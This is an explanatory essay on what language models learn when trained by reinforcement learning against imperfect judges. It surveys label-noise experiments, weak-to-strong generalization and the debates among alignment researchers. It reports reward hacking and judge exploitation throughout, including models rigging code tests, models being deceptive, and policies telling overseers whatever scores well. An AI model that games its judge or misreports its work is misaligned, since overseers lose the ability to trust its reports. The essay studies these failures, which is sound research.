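# Do AI models trained against an imperfect judge learn what it means to reward, or its mistakes?

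## What does it mean for a policy to learn a judge's concept or its errors?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its attempts a numerical score and adjusting it to score higher. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. The model writes answers, a *judge* scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge can be a person, a computer program or, very often, a second language model. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

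Designers choose a judge to measure a property they want, such as correctness or helpfulness. That property is the *intended concept*, and no judge measures it perfectly. A judge that is right nine times in ten will give many wrong scores over a training run, and the algorithm can't tell them from the right ones. Researchers disagree about what the policy learns from this mixture. It may learn the property that most of the scores follow while the mistakes cancel out, or it may learn the mistakes as well, or even favour them where they make a high score easier to get.

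### Why designers rely on judges

A simple program can score some tasks, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. Even these checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that a checker that compares text character by character may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. But no such program exists for much of what people want from a language model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, calls these tasks "fuzzy" and gives writing quality and open-ended research as examples. Coding is partly fuzzy too, since good code should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. People could grade such work, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone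 can read fast enough for training.

Medical advice is a good example because an answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded answers with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria written for each question. One criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

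Earlier systems relied more directly on human judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. People rate or compare a model's outputs, developers fit a *reward model* that imitates those ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the reward model. Human approval can differ from actual quality here too. In one example from the paper, people watching flat images trained a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object, because to them that looked the same as reaching for it.

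### One step of training

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. It generally isn't: the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. In a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy first writes several different answers to the question, perhaps four, perhaps sixteen. The judge scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the average of its group:

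$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores, which measures their spread, and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of answer $i$. If the judge passes one answer out of four (score 1) and fails the rest (score 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantage more probable and answers with negative advantage less probable, and repeats this over many questions. If the judge passes all four answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

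The same weights produce every answer, so making one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely. If the passing answer warned about bleeding, but also used clinical vocabulary and ran longer than the others, one comparison can't show which of these features led to the pass. Over thousands of groups, the features that most reliably accompany a pass spread, whether or not the designers intended them. Gupta and Joshi observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including mistaken passes.

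This differs from *supervised learning*, which Sutton and Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, define as learning from labelled examples provided by a knowledgeable supervisor. If a physician labels 10,000 medical answers and gets 500 wrong, the learner faces only those 500 mistakes, whatever it does. A reinforcement learner produces its own examples. Sutton and Barto stress that it isn't told which actions to take, so it has to discover the rewarding ones by trying them, and then prefer those. The scores it receives now therefore affect which answers the judge sees later. If the judge mistakenly passes a certain kind of answer, the policy writes more of that kind, and the judge gets more chances to repeat the mistake. The policy can also drift away from kinds of answer that the judge wrongly fails.

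The three-step procedure with human ratings involves both sorts of learning. The reward model learns from a collection of ratings through supervised learning, and the policy then learns by searching for answers that the reward model scores highly. Evidence about how well a network learns despite bad labels therefore applies directly to the reward model and only indirectly to the policy.

### Kinds of judge error

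A *false positive* rewards a bad answer. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that three stronger models unanimously rejected. The largest group, 36%, involved criteria with several parts. For example, if a criterion for the warfarin question requires the answer to advise against ibuprofen and explain the bleeding risk, a judge that gives credit for the advice alone makes this error.

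A judge makes a *false negative* error when it fails to reward a good answer. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), language-model judges marked some medical answers incomplete although a clinician had accepted them, mostly over gaps that did not matter clinically. In roughly 80% of those cases, the judge's complaint was unrelated to anything the clinician had remarked on. For example, a judge would make this kind of error if it failed a sound answer about warfarin for leaving out knee exercises.

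Either kind of error can be random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the line formally. Let $r^*$ be the *true reward*, the score an error-free judge of the intended concept would give, and $\tilde r$ the score the actual judge gives, each either 1 or 0. Errors are *random* when

$$P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0, x, y) = \rho^+ \quad \text{and} \quad P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1, x, y) = \rho^-$$

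with the same two numbers $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ for every question $x$ and every answer $y$. Once we know whether an answer is good, nothing else about it changes the chance of a mistake, and so nothing the policy does can change these rates. Errors are *systematic* when some feature of the question or answer does change the chance. If that feature belongs to the answer and sets off the error, it is a *trigger*.

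A judge that passes a sound warfarin answer on one run and fails the identical text on the next is making something close to a random error, and real judges do this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a strong model compared pairs of answers to 50 general prompts ten times each, with identical inputs and its randomness setting at zero, and its verdicts flipped 6.4% of the time on average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a rate near 14% for two other judges with the randomness turned up. Neither result is strictly random error, because the flips were clustered. In the first experiment, all of them came from ten close comparisons out of the 50.

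A judge that mistakes medical-sounding prose for good medicine makes a systematic error. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, lists confusing surface presentation with substance among the known failures of judges. Such a judge might pass the dangerous answer "no clinically significant interaction at standard analgesic doses" and fail the correct one, "Don't. Together they can make you bleed badly." Running the judge again would not expose the error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first and so would agree with itself on every repeat.

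A judge's errors can fall mostly in one direction and still be random. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one language-model judge passed 16 answers out of 50 that the stricter clinician had failed, and failed only one that the clinician had passed. A judge that passed bad answers at random and never failed a good one would look just as lopsided. To call the errors systematic, one has to know which bad answers the judge passed.

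The policy also cannot use every systematic error. If a judge passes any answer to a question about children's doses, the question triggers the error, and the policy does not choose its questions. An *exploitable* error is a false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a judge passes wrong answers that use clinical vocabulary, the policy can easily produce that vocabulary.

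### Three things the policy might learn

Suppose the warfarin patient adds, "Please use simple words, I don't follow medical terms." The designers want a plain, correct warning, but the judge gives higher scores to clinical prose. The policy's response depends on what it learned in training.

If it has learned the intended concept, it writes the plain warning and takes the lower score.

The policy may instead have learned the concept and picked up the judge's particular errors as habits. In that case, it gives the correct warning in clinical language, despite the request. The habit shows up in ordinary use, when no one is scoring the answer. It also persists if the designers switch to a judge that dislikes jargon, until further training gradually removes it.

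Or the policy may have learned *judge-pleasing*, a general aim of producing whatever the judge will score highly. It too writes clinical prose for this judge, but if told that a panel of patients will do the scoring, it immediately switches to simple words. A bigger concern for the designers is that this judge passes fluent wrong answers as readily as fluent right ones, so a policy that aims to please it has no reason to choose the right ones.

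All three policies write much the same thing on questions where the judge and designers agree. Even on this question, habit and judge-pleasing produce the same text as long as the judge stays the same, which is one reason discussions conflate them. *Reward hacking*, the usual name for scoring well without doing the intended task, describes the behaviour but not its cause. An Alignment Forum post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says people often fail to distinguish "kludges", patchworks of aims fitted to the training tasks, from motives directed at reward itself, and argues that the two lead to very different behaviour later on. A competent reward-seeker has a reason to invent new ways of getting reward when circumstances change, whereas a kludge is unlikely to generalise to strategies that training never touched. The post also allows for a policy with long-range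 goals of its own that scores well merely to get through training. An earlier post in the same line, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, traces the disagreement to two pictures of reward, as something a model comes to pursue or as something that shapes context-dependent patterns in the model. Both posts reason from a model of selection. Which picture fits actual systems is an empirical question, and evidence for judge-pleasing is only starting to appear.

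Habits learned from a reward signal are well documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and traces this to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures above other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, but as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. This looks like a habit, because a policy that aimed to please the judge would have had no reason to mention goblins where they didn't affect its score, unless it could not tell which setting it was in. Some of the spread probably came from later supervised training, since OpenAI also found the creatures in the text it used for that.

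### What a judge's accuracy leaves out

People usually summarise a judge by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match a trusted reference, and this figure is useful. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy on medical questions against two judges, one that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria and one that agreed on 92.1%. Under the weaker judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off, and the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Under the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel members are also language models, but they agree with medical experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

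But a judge's accuracy does not determine which of the three lessons a policy will learn. In a made-up example, half of a policy's medical answers are correct. Four in every hundred answers use heavy clinical vocabulary, and half of those are correct. Judge A's only mistake is to pass wrong answers written in that vocabulary, so it makes two errors per hundred answers and is 98% accurate. Judge B flips one verdict in ten at random, so it is 90% accurate. If training then teaches the policy to write everything in clinical vocabulary while half its answers are still wrong, Judge A passes every answer. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and learning stops because all the answers in each group get the same score. Judge B is still 90% accurate and still scores right answers above wrong ones on average.

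The policy doesn't have to do that. Judge A also gives full marks to correct plain answers, so the policy could get better at medicine instead. The outcome depends a lot on which is easier to learn, and the 98% figure doesn't measure that.

Egashira and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment. They trained models on arithmetic with a judge that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one, then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the correct value or only those below it. The narrower range produced fewer false positives at the start but left the models worse at arithmetic, probably because one-sided errors push the policy towards over- or underestimating. Youden's index, the rate at which a judge passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones, accounts for the two kinds of error separately, but it is still an average over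 whatever answers the tester collected.

If a judge made no errors, a policy that had learned the intended concept and one that had learned to get high scores from the judge would give the same answers throughout training, so measuring the judge could not distinguish them.

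## What are the arguments on each side?

Optimists and pessimists both accept that real judges make errors. They disagree about what kind of errors judges make and whether models are likely to learn what the judge means to reward or its mistakes.

### The optimistic argument

The optimistic case has four premises:

1. The judge is right much more often than it is wrong.
2. Its errors are scattered, or close to random.
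3. The intended concept is simpler than the intended concept plus a long list of exceptions.
4. When several rules fit the training signal, gradient training (adjusting a network's weights in many small steps) tends to find a simple one.

If all four conditions hold, the policy learns the concept, and the judge's errors mostly slow its learning. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a few dozen dangerous answers about drug interactions that have nothing in common except being wrong. A policy could gain reward from these mistakes only by memorising each one, which would not help it with the next question.

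The evidence for the premise about simple rules comes from how networks perform on examples withheld from training. Zack M. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a fictional debate between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, describes a small network that researchers trained on 80% of the possible problems in addition modulo 59, where the count goes back to zero after 58. About 700 of the 3,481 problems were withheld, each with 59 possible answers, so roughly 59<sup>700</sup> functions agree with the training data. The network nevertheless learned a real algorithm for modular addition and got the withheld problems right. Simplicia credits the *inductive biases* of the training method, its tendency to produce some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

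Every label in that experiment was correct, though, so it can't show what happens when some are wrong. For that, optimists point out that networks can learn to read handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the right label is more common than any single wrong one. They argue that a judge with a few biases should therefore cause only a small loss of quality.

The premise that the intended concept is simple is easier to accept for arithmetic than for helpfulness. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, may help. A model trained on millions of pages about medicine probably has some internal representation of sound medical advice, so reinforcement learning only has to make the model act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the premise for alignment as a whole in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks that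 general competence has a fairly simple core, which is why training finds it, but that wanting what people want has no such core.

### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic case needs three premises:

1. A judge's errors are regular, which is to say systematic.
2. A regular error is cheap to learn, because one short rule covers every instance of it.
3. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, whatever the reason it earned it.

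If these conditions hold, a policy that has learned both the concept and the judge's error will score higher than one that has learned only the concept, so training will favour it.

Item 20 of Yudkowsky's list is the best-known statement of this view. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the rule that best predicts their ratings must also predict their mistakes. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment, not the learner, which means that a better learning algorithm would fit the mistakes more closely.

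The item's most alarming claim is that a system would kill human raters if it perfectly learned what they reward and perfectly maximised it. Current models do neither perfectly. Even if the claim is true, it leaves open how much harm a model does when it learns some of a judge's errors and exploits them some of the time, which is what the optimists are asking about.

In Davis's debate, Doomimir argues that a sufficiently strong planner will eventually work out how to fool the person who labels its plans. He says replacing the person with a language model doesn't help, because the planner will then work out how to fool the model. Simplicia accepts that training the wrong thing could end badly, but denies that ordinary engineering is bound to fail.

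### One error rate, two costs

A numerical example helps clarify the disagreement about scattered and regular errors. Suppose a judge passes or fails 100,000 medical answers and gets 5,000 verdicts (5%) wrong. Suppose also that a learner already knows what a good medical answer is. The question is how many more bits of information it would have to store to reproduce all of the judge's verdicts, including the mistakes.

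If the errors are scattered, the learner needs a list of which verdicts were wrong. The shortest such list takes about

$$100{,}000 \times H(0.05) \approx 28{,}600 \text{ bits}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H$ is the *binary entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record a yes-or-no outcome that comes out "yes" with probability $p$. That is nearly six bits for every error. The list is also useless for answer number 100,001.

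Now suppose that all 5,000 errors occur because the judge passes every bad answer that uses heavy clinical vocabulary. One rule then covers them all. Picking one feature out of a billion candidates takes 30 bits, so the rule takes perhaps a few dozen bits to state. It replaces the whole list of errors and also predicts the judge's next mistake.

Real errors will usually be less regular than this. If the vocabulary appears in 6,000 bad answers and the judge passes only 5,000 of them, the learner also has to record which 1,000 the judge caught. That takes about 3,900 bits, so the rule and its exceptions still take about a seventh as many bits as the full list.

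A regular error doesn't have to be common for a rule to describe it in fewer bits than a list of exceptions. At a 5% error rate, flagging one wrong verdict takes about 4.3 bits, so a 30-bit rule becomes the shorter description after seven or eight errors. Eight errors in 100,000 verdicts would barely change the judge's accuracy.

So the same preference for simplicity supports the optimists if errors are scattered and the pessimists if they are regular.

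These figures are only a guide, because gradient descent does not directly minimise description length. It starts from the weights the model already has and takes small steps that improve performance on the latest batch of examples, until the developers stop it. How easily a network can represent a rule may also differ from how briefly the rule can be stated in English. The choice of formal measure matters too. By one argument, a search for the shortest computer program would tend to find a rule that models the judge, while a search for small circuits, built from a limited number of simple operations, would tend to find one that does the task directly. Nobody knows which search is more like the way large networks learn.

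The learner in the example also differs from a policy because it reproduces verdicts, as a reward model does, whereas a policy gains only from the judge's errors that raise its score. If a judge is fooled only by clinical vocabulary, a policy that answers 70% of questions correctly could raise its average score from 0.70 to 1 by using that vocabulary in every answer. A policy that is right 99% of the time would gain only 0.01. The incentive to exploit the judge is greatest on tasks the policy can't yet do, which are also the tasks where its designers most need a reliable judge.

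### Predicting the judge

A judge may have hundreds of systematic errors. If each takes 30 bits to learn, learning 200 separately would take 6,000 bits. The single rule "write whatever this judge would pass" covers them all, including errors that have not come up yet. The number of bits needed to learn this rule depends on how hard the judge is to predict.

In a thought experiment from alignment research, developers train one system both to trade shares and to answer questions about the world. They want it to report everything it knows, so if it buys a stock because it has worked out that two companies are in merger talks, it should mention the talks when asked. But they can train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and at least two policies do well on those. The *intended policy* answers honestly, to the best of its knowledge. The *instrumental policy* gives whatever answer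 will score well, for instance by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers throughout training but differ on questions that people can't answer, such as whether two companies are holding unannounced merger talks.

Many machine learning researchers expect training to produce the intended policy, since "answer as well as you can" seems like the simpler rule. Pessimists give three reasons for doubt. If the training answers contain predictable mistakes, the instrumental policy fits those answers better than an honest policy does. If the system already has to predict people to do its work, it has most of what the instrumental policy needs, whereas reporting its own knowledge in plain language may require new machinery. And the system may reach its answers by first translating what it knows into human concepts, which would lose anything those concepts can't express.

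Optimists count on pretraining to supply the intended concept, but it also supplies knowledge of how people judge, so it could make either the intended rule or the judge's mistakes easy to learn.

### Is a roughly right judge good enough?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a written dialogue in which Eli Tyre questions John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, about item 20. Tyre accepts that human ratings are biased but doesn't see why that should be lethal. He suggests that a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should lose a little value where it is off and do fine elsewhere.

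Wentworth replies that an approximation is safe if it is roughly right everywhere, and that human ratings aren't. In many situations they are very far from what people want. The claim has a simple mathematical form. Let $r^*(y)$ be the true reward for answer $y$, now allowed to take any value from 0 to 1, and let $g(y)$ be the judge's score. Suppose the judge is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any answer. If $\hat y$ is the answer the judge scores highest and $y^*$ is the best answer, then

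$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; g(\hat y)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; g(y^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; r^*(y^*)-2\varepsilon$$

If the judge's score is never off by more than $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the answer it scores highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best available answer, however hard the policy searches. The bound fails if 0.05 is only the judge's *average* error. The judge could score 95% of answers correctly and give full marks to the other 5%, all of them worthless. A search for the highest score could then end on one of the worthless answers.

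Tyre gives a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he set himself a target of pages to read per day, and soon began choosing lighter, faster books. It seemed to him that the measure was simply imperfect, with no strange new situation involved. But pages per day is a very poor measure for light books, and this did little harm until the target gave him a reason to read more of them. In terms of the inequality, the measure was accurate only for the books he used to choose.

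"Everywhere" is also stricter than necessary. Tyre points out that errors about situations that never come up do no harm, but he mostly withdraws this concession because very capable systems would create situations that nobody had foreseen. Wentworth says that, depending on the setting and the system's capability, a judge can sometimes make larger errors on answers that both it and an error-free judge would score very low.

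Wentworth uses a theme park as an everyday example of bad ratings. A visitor might spend 95% of the day in queues, but queues make up only about 30% of what they remember. A park that optimised for ratings collected afterwards would have little reason to shorten the queues.

Tyre's best reply is that a very large number of examples might be enough. He imagines developers giving a system a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, along with similar ones he wouldn't, such as going camping and hating it. His own idea of happiness is fuzzy, so he doesn't need the system to match it exactly. He compares the aim to bounding a volume rather than hitting a point, since enough examples might set a limit on every dimension that matters. He wouldn't mind if the system still decided that happy people could just as well be computer emulations, but he hopes a trillion examples would stop it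 from filling the world with beings that act happy and feel nothing, which he would mind very much.

The reply works for gaps in the data, but it assumes that the labels are right. If the people labelling the examples share a bias, more of their labels won't remove it. A trillion ratings from people who mistake clinical vocabulary for good medicine would give a very precise but wrong estimate of how much that vocabulary should count.

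Wentworth objects to a different part of the argument, its appeal to fuzziness. In Wentworth's example, Alice asks Bob for a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale, and Bob hands her a petunia. Alice's uncertainty about what she wants doesn't mean any of the four will do. Tyre replies that training gives the system far more information than one undefined word does, more like a million rounds of twenty questions.

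### Knowing a concept and aiming at it

Wentworth concedes that things might turn out all right if developers managed to aim a system at the "pretty good" concept of happiness that Tyre describes. Wentworth also expects such a system to have a recognisably human concept of happiness, with or without labelled examples. But having the concept doesn't mean that the system's planning aims at it. Ratings determine reward, so wherever ratings and happiness differ during training, a system that pursues high ratings will earn more reward than one that pursues happiness.

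The argument depends on the judge making errors. If raters knew everything, doing what they intend and seeking high ratings would earn the same reward, so something else, perhaps simplicity, would decide which aim the model learned. The two aims could still lead to different behaviour later.

Pessimists disagree about the outcome. Wentworth expects the system to try to please the judge, aiming at its own idea of the rating process. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the list that training hard on an exact objective doesn't produce a system that pursues that objective. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally set out to do that. On this view, the system might end up pursuing something that neither its designers nor its judge ever rewarded as such. Item 20 would then describe what is wrong with the ratings without settling what the system comes to pursue.

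Tyre is not convinced that pleasing the judge would become the policy's main aim. Early in training, a policy has no detailed model of its judge, and it may learn simpler lessons first. From penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it might learn that violating anyone's bodily autonomy is very bad. It has to generalise at least that far, or it will treat each new weapon as an exception. But if it generalises further, to "these are the things that the raters penalise", the lesson no longer protects against harms the raters would miss. Tyre hopes the policy will stop in between, but admits that this is an odd thing to rely on.

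Wentworth answers that the more general an intelligence is, the more it works by explicit search over its concepts and the less it depends on fixed urges. Tyre offers GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as a counterexample. It seemed to him fairly general but closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. He still tentatively accepts Wentworth's argument as a good guess, though he expects these systems to surprise everyone.

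### Positions in 2026

By 2026 researchers had evidence from heavily trained models, but they still disagreed about what it showed. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has been optimistic for years, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Leike concedes that the outcome was uncertain when companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, because some theories predicted that models trained to act on their own would learn to deceive. Among the first heavily trained models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were frequently deceptive.

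*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also scored better on several measures of alignment, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. It also lists reward hacking and dishonesty among the problems not fully solved, and concludes that the improvement falls short of what the rising stakes require. The trend is some evidence against the view that models exploit their judges more as they become more capable. But it is weak evidence about what training does by default, because developers also improved their judges and training tasks over the same period.

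Ryan Greenblatt is more worried. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes models that try to look as if they have completed a task, and suspects that poor incentives in reinforcement learning are the main cause. That fits the pessimists' premise that training reinforces whatever earns reward. But Greenblatt attributes much of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, to a mix of motivations that happened to do well in training, which is closer to Tyre's pile of rules of thumb than to the single aim Wentworth expected. Greenblatt sees no sign of deliberate sabotage in this behaviour, but still thinks this kind of misalignment would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

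## What do networks learn from labels that are sometimes wrong?

The optimists' example of handwritten digits comes from an experiment with small networks that classified images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labelled images and added $\alpha$ copies of each one with randomly drawn labels. The number of reliable labels therefore stayed the same as the number of random ones grew. The researchers then tested each network on new, correctly labelled images.

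With ten digits, a random label is correct one time in ten, so at $\alpha = 100$ about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A network with four layers still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each reliable one. Larger networks were generally more accurate with noisy labels, and the simplest network reached only 40% on the digits at $\alpha = 100$.

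Rolnick and colleagues explain this by averaging. Each training step combines the corrections from a batch of examples. Corrections from random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, while those from the correct label, which is slightly more common, add up. As this predicts, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise. Noisier data also required more reliable labels. With ten random labels per reliable one, a network needed about 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, and with fifty it needed about 10,000.

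### When one wrong label catches up

Real mistakes aren't spread evenly. People confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0, for example. Rolnick and colleagues therefore also tested uneven noise, with $\alpha = 20$. When the random labels are uniform, 14.3% of the labels for each digit are correct, and each of the nine wrong labels makes up 9.5%. They then made one wrong label more and more common until it matched the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the wrong label was almost as common as the correct one, then fell steeply to around 50% when the two were equally common.

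The cliff is what one would expect if networks learn the most common label for each kind of image. The experiment stopped when the correct label and a wrong one were equally common, but if most images of a 1 carried the label 7, a network would presumably learn to call them 7s. Yudkowsky's raters make predictable errors, so their usual verdict is wrong in some kinds of case. The digit experiments included no such cases.

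The errors also depended only on which digit the image showed, so no network could learn, for example, that sevens with a bar across the stem get the label 1. Egashira and colleagues would call all of this noise random, including the lopsided kind.

The huge ratios of wrong to right labels also depend on having many wrong labels to choose from. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, and with probability $p$ the correct one is replaced by one of the others, each equally likely. The correct label is still the most common as long as

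$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this threshold, and with enough data, networks that estimate label probabilities accurately match the best possible classifier. For ten digits, the threshold is 90% wrong labels. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, $K = 2$ and the threshold is 50%, because there is only one wrong label to give. The made-up Judge A was 98% accurate overall, but it passed every wrong answer in clinical vocabulary, so its error rate on those answers was 100%, far above the threshold.

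### The top choice and the other probabilities

A classifier gives every label a probability, and researchers usually grade it on the most probable one. This can hide a good deal of what the network has learned. The standard training objective, cross-entropy, reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. In the digit experiment with uniform noise and $m$ possible labels, those ideal probabilities are

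$$\hat y_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 + \alpha/m}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \hat y_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\alpha/m}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 20$ and $m = 10$, the network assigns a probability of 14.3% to the correct digit and 9.5% to each wrong digit. It is always right when graded on its top choice, but it would be right only one time in seven if it drew its answer at random from these probabilities. Critics of the optimistic reading therefore argue that the networks may have learned the errors quite faithfully, and that grading only the top choice hid this.

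A language model draws its answers at random, one token at a time. Suppose a model learns by imitating written advice, 20% of which says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. If the model learns the proportions exactly, its top choice is always right, but one patient in five is told the combination is safe. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a task involves 20 separate decisions and the model has learned to get each one wrong 5% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its attempts. Taking the top choice at each decision would get all 20 right.

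Developers can reduce the randomness when the model is in use. Halving the usual randomness setting would turn the 80/20 split on ibuprofen into about 94/6. They have less freedom to do this during reinforcement learning, because the algorithm learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score.

A network's top choice can also reproduce errors in its training labels. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the dogs in a training set as cats and trained a standard image network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network called roughly 30% of dogs cats and treated the other classes normally. A network that learned the majority label for dogs would have made almost no such mistakes. The result probably differs from the digit results because this network fitted its training labels more closely.

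However, accuracy in the 2017 results declined as uniform noise increased, even though the correct label was always the most common. The network learning label proportions can't explain that decline. Finite data seems to be the reason, since accuracy didn't decline at all when Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch.

### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

A judge's mistakes come from a person or a model with habits, so a better test uses labels from a real but limited labeller. OpenAI researchers built one in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they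 also trained the larger model on correct labels, to see the best it could do. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels would be right 90% of the time, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor scores 0.

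The models came from the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old. In almost every setting, the students beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. In chess, the result depended on the size of the gap, and students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the task a reward model performs. There they usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

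The students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. One sign is that they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. On a yes-or-no task, a student that never repeated an error could agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor at most 60% of the time. Another sign is that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping each run at its best point, as identified using correct labels, would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on reply preferences.

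How much of the remaining error comes from copying is disputed. On a rough, pessimistic reading of the plots for language tasks, the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, and the student agrees with it on 90% of those. On the other 40%, the student repeats the wrong answer about 70% of the time. On this reading, the student is wrong on $6 + 28 = 34$ questions in every hundred, and 28 of those errors are also the supervisor's.

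But the questions a weak model gets wrong are often hard, and a strong model trained on correct labels would get some of them wrong too. Two models of equal size, both trained on correct labels, would share many mistakes without copying each other. The 28 is therefore an upper limit on copying, and the more often a student trained on correct labels makes the same errors, the lower the true figure is.

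Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them and nothing in the training encouraged them to disagree. Burns and colleagues also reduced copying by adding a term to the objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

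The researchers warn against reading too much into the trend. Large models learned from text written by people, so they may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than at predicting the odd mistakes of a small network.

### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

In an appendix to the same paper, Burns and colleagues tested this by making the supervisor's errors either easy or impossible to predict. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a simple classifier given only some of these features, while the student was given all of them and could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right.

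For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random to make a set that was just as accurate. The student trained on this set became much more accurate than its labels.

The most informative experiment combines random and systematic errors. Burns and colleagues took a supervisor that had access to 300 features, randomly flipped some of its labels and trained a student on them. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. A student with enough data should do this, because it can average out the flips but can't distinguish the supervisor's own mistakes from the task.

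The researchers also compared several kinds of mistake on full language tasks at the same error rate, and the results varied widely. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest questions, the student learned the errors quickly. When the labels were flipped at random, it often kept improving throughout training.

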